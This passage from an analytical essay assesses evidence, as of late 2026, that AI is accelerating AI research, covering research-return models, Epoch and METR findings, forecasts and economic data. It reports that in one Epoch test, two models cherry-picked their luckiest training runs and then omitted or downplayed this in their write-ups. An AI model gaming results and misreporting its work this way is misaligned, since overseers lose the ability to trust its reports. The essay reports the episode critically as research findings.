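Taking over the work would speed up progress once. For progress to keep speeding up, doubling the research effort has to more than double the quality of the result. Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then

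$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

At $r = 1$ growth is exponential. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before. At 3.6 it takes 61 percent as long, but at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow. The range therefore includes both explosive growth and a sharp slowdown. A low $r$ limits progress less than a return factor $k$ below 1 does, because improvements keep coming, though at ever longer intervals.

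With $r$ at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. But the seventh would take only three months, about as long as it takes to train a new model. To keep accelerating, the loop would then need shorter training runs or larger improvements from each one. Forethought thinks the fastest possible pace might be about a hundred times the recent one.

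For chips, Forethought estimates an $r$ of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The Moore's law figures from Bloom and his co-authors give about the same $r$, with 21 doublings of transistors for a little over four doublings of research effort, even though they measured a fall in research productivity. Falling productivity per researcher therefore doesn't rule out an explosion if better chips also make it possible to run more AI researchers. But the $r$ for thinking alone must be lower, because those improvements also took expensive laboratories and equipment.

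The estimates also leave out regulation, conflict and other obstacles people might create, and they assume that AI does all the work in a loop. If only part of that work were automated, the loop would be much weaker, as it was with Engelbart's tools.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. People still build the chip factories, and investors pay for them because they expect AI to be profitable, so fast growth in chip production doesn't show that the production loop has begun.

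### Who has the ideas?

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two tests from 2026 mostly support this view.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on agents that tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they completed all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

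The research group Epoch AI set a more measurable task. It gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialized AI chips to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access.

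OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which amounts to no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35 percent on a more generous count, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. The best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true average. The models' reasoning shows that they recognized this problem, yet Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

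Newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. This complicates what the researchers expected in 2024, because engineering that works in an ordinary project may not be good enough to make a new training method succeed.

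The test covers a single invention, and Epoch chose one that had worked. Human researchers also pursue many ideas that fail, and most of them would probably not have matched this method in 3,000 hours of computing either. The 15 percent figure therefore measures AI against a successful piece of human research, a higher standard than the average attempt.

Some improvements also need more originality than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrates this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, people introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting the model during training, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 and gave other researchers a method to build on. In January 2026, an AI system made a piece of code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. This was useful,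 but it did not give other researchers a new method. The engineers who had set the task called the system's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

AI has now had original ideas in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. People had posed the problem and developed the mathematics around it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, but in eighty years nobody had disproved the conjecture.

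Proofs are unusually well suited to AI because checking them requires no experiments. A new training method, by contrast, can look promising on paper and then fail after weeks of computing. The Erdős result also does not improve the next model. It is strong evidence that AI can invent, but not that its inventions feed back into AI research.

### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken a little over four months at the earlier pace. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score was above the earlier trend.

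One unusually good model isn't enough to establish a new trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence, from four measures of capability. For each measure, Epoch fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. This is a fairer test than the comparisons between Hanson's growth modes and a hyperbola, because extra parameters don't help a curve predict data it hasn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

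Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People developed that technique, so the acceleration is compatible with AI being an ordinary technology that improved unusually fast for a year. It is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it.

Index points also lack a natural unit such as a person or a transistor. If the scale gave more points for the hardest problems, the same models would appear to be improving faster. The length of a task is easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for one from early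 2026. From 2022 to 2025 the length rose eight- to tenfold each year, which is extremely fast but roughly exponential.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### A speed-up inside one company

METR looked for the feedback loop directly at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can check little of it.

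METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's central figure for the new pace was 1.9 times the old one. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

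*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the speed-up at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, and at only 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. The benchmarks also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

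Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80 percent therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. Public data are more ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Only the unreleased models make continuing acceleration clear. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had doubted that AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. One of the explanations he preferred was that Mythos was simply a much larger model. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against that explanation for the year as a whole, but size may explain part of the jump.

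### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing goes into its training and on how efficiently the software uses that computing. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model in which these matter equally and computing stays on its old path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

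Cotra estimates that the required increase is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close to this estimate.

But such reports tend to be too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Cotra's calculation also assumes extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If some experiments are indispensable, even unlimited labour might not double the pace. In that case, AI must have contributed less than METR thinks, or Anthropic must have found ways to learn more from each experiment.

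A very good tool could also double the pace of research once. If AI made research permanently twice as fast and then had no further effect, progress would be exponential again, with a shorter doubling time. A self-sustaining loop requires the speed-up to keep growing. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered an estimate that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times its old level by May 2026 and 1.7 times by November. That would be a rapid increase, but two estimates are too few to establish a trend.

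### Forecasts decades apart

The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects the increase to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

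These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on the same METR report or on other data from Anthropic, so they are much less independent than they appear.

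The change in the forecasts was also abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had changed their earlier dates only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November. When an event with such a low forecast probability seems to happen, the model is probably wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say so. They list possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion about which is right.

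The group doesn't always expect too little progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by several of the same people, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports much later dates. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

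The forecasts differ partly because a superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one field, while the broader milestone requires AI to master every occupation. But the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts at almost everything before 2028. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so different definitions can't explain most of the twenty-year gap.

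The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, so some members might now give earlier dates. A more basic disagreement may be whether research on AI can speed up everything else. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI researchers quickly produce AI that can do nearly all other intellectual work. Someone who expects each profession to need its own data, products and years of practical experience would give a much later date, even if AI research became very fast.

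### Growth in the third quarter

The wider economy shows no sign of a break yet. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country, but output would still take about 16 years to double, compared with weeks in the new growth mode that Hanson forecast.

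Even the 4.3 percent doesn't measure what AI can do, because part of the upward revision came from business investment linked to AI. A new data centre adds to output while people are building it, whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. Railways caused investment booms in the same way. Output per hour worked is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that it rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years.

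One explanation is that the effects are delayed. People are adopting AI quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. But using a model every day is more like installing an electric motor in a factory than redesigning the factory around it. Organizations may need years to rearrange their work, and the statistics would show little effect until they did.

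AI may instead turn out to be a tool like earlier ones, with large but limited effects. High test scores don't always mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index. If people still have to check and repair most of the work, they save much less time than one would expect from the scores.

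Productivity figures can't yet separate these explanations. Suppose that over five years AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy. The total saving is 2.5 percent, or about half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. A saving of that size could also be either an early stage of something much larger or most of what AI will ever contribute.

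The predictions of the two explanations differ more over the longer term. If AI resembles computers, productivity growth should rise for some years and then fall back, as it did in the United States after the boom that began in the mid-1990s. If the effects are merely late, growth should keep rising as more organizations adapt.

A feedback loop in AI research could also begin without changing either figure. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip research alone can't sustain acceleration. AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after AI and robots have taken over chip production, which takes years. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore strong evidence that the break hasn't yet reached the economy, but only weak evidence that it hasn't begun in the laboratories.

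The forecast for AI researchers is easier to test. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and AI still multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the feedback loop, whatever happens to productivity.
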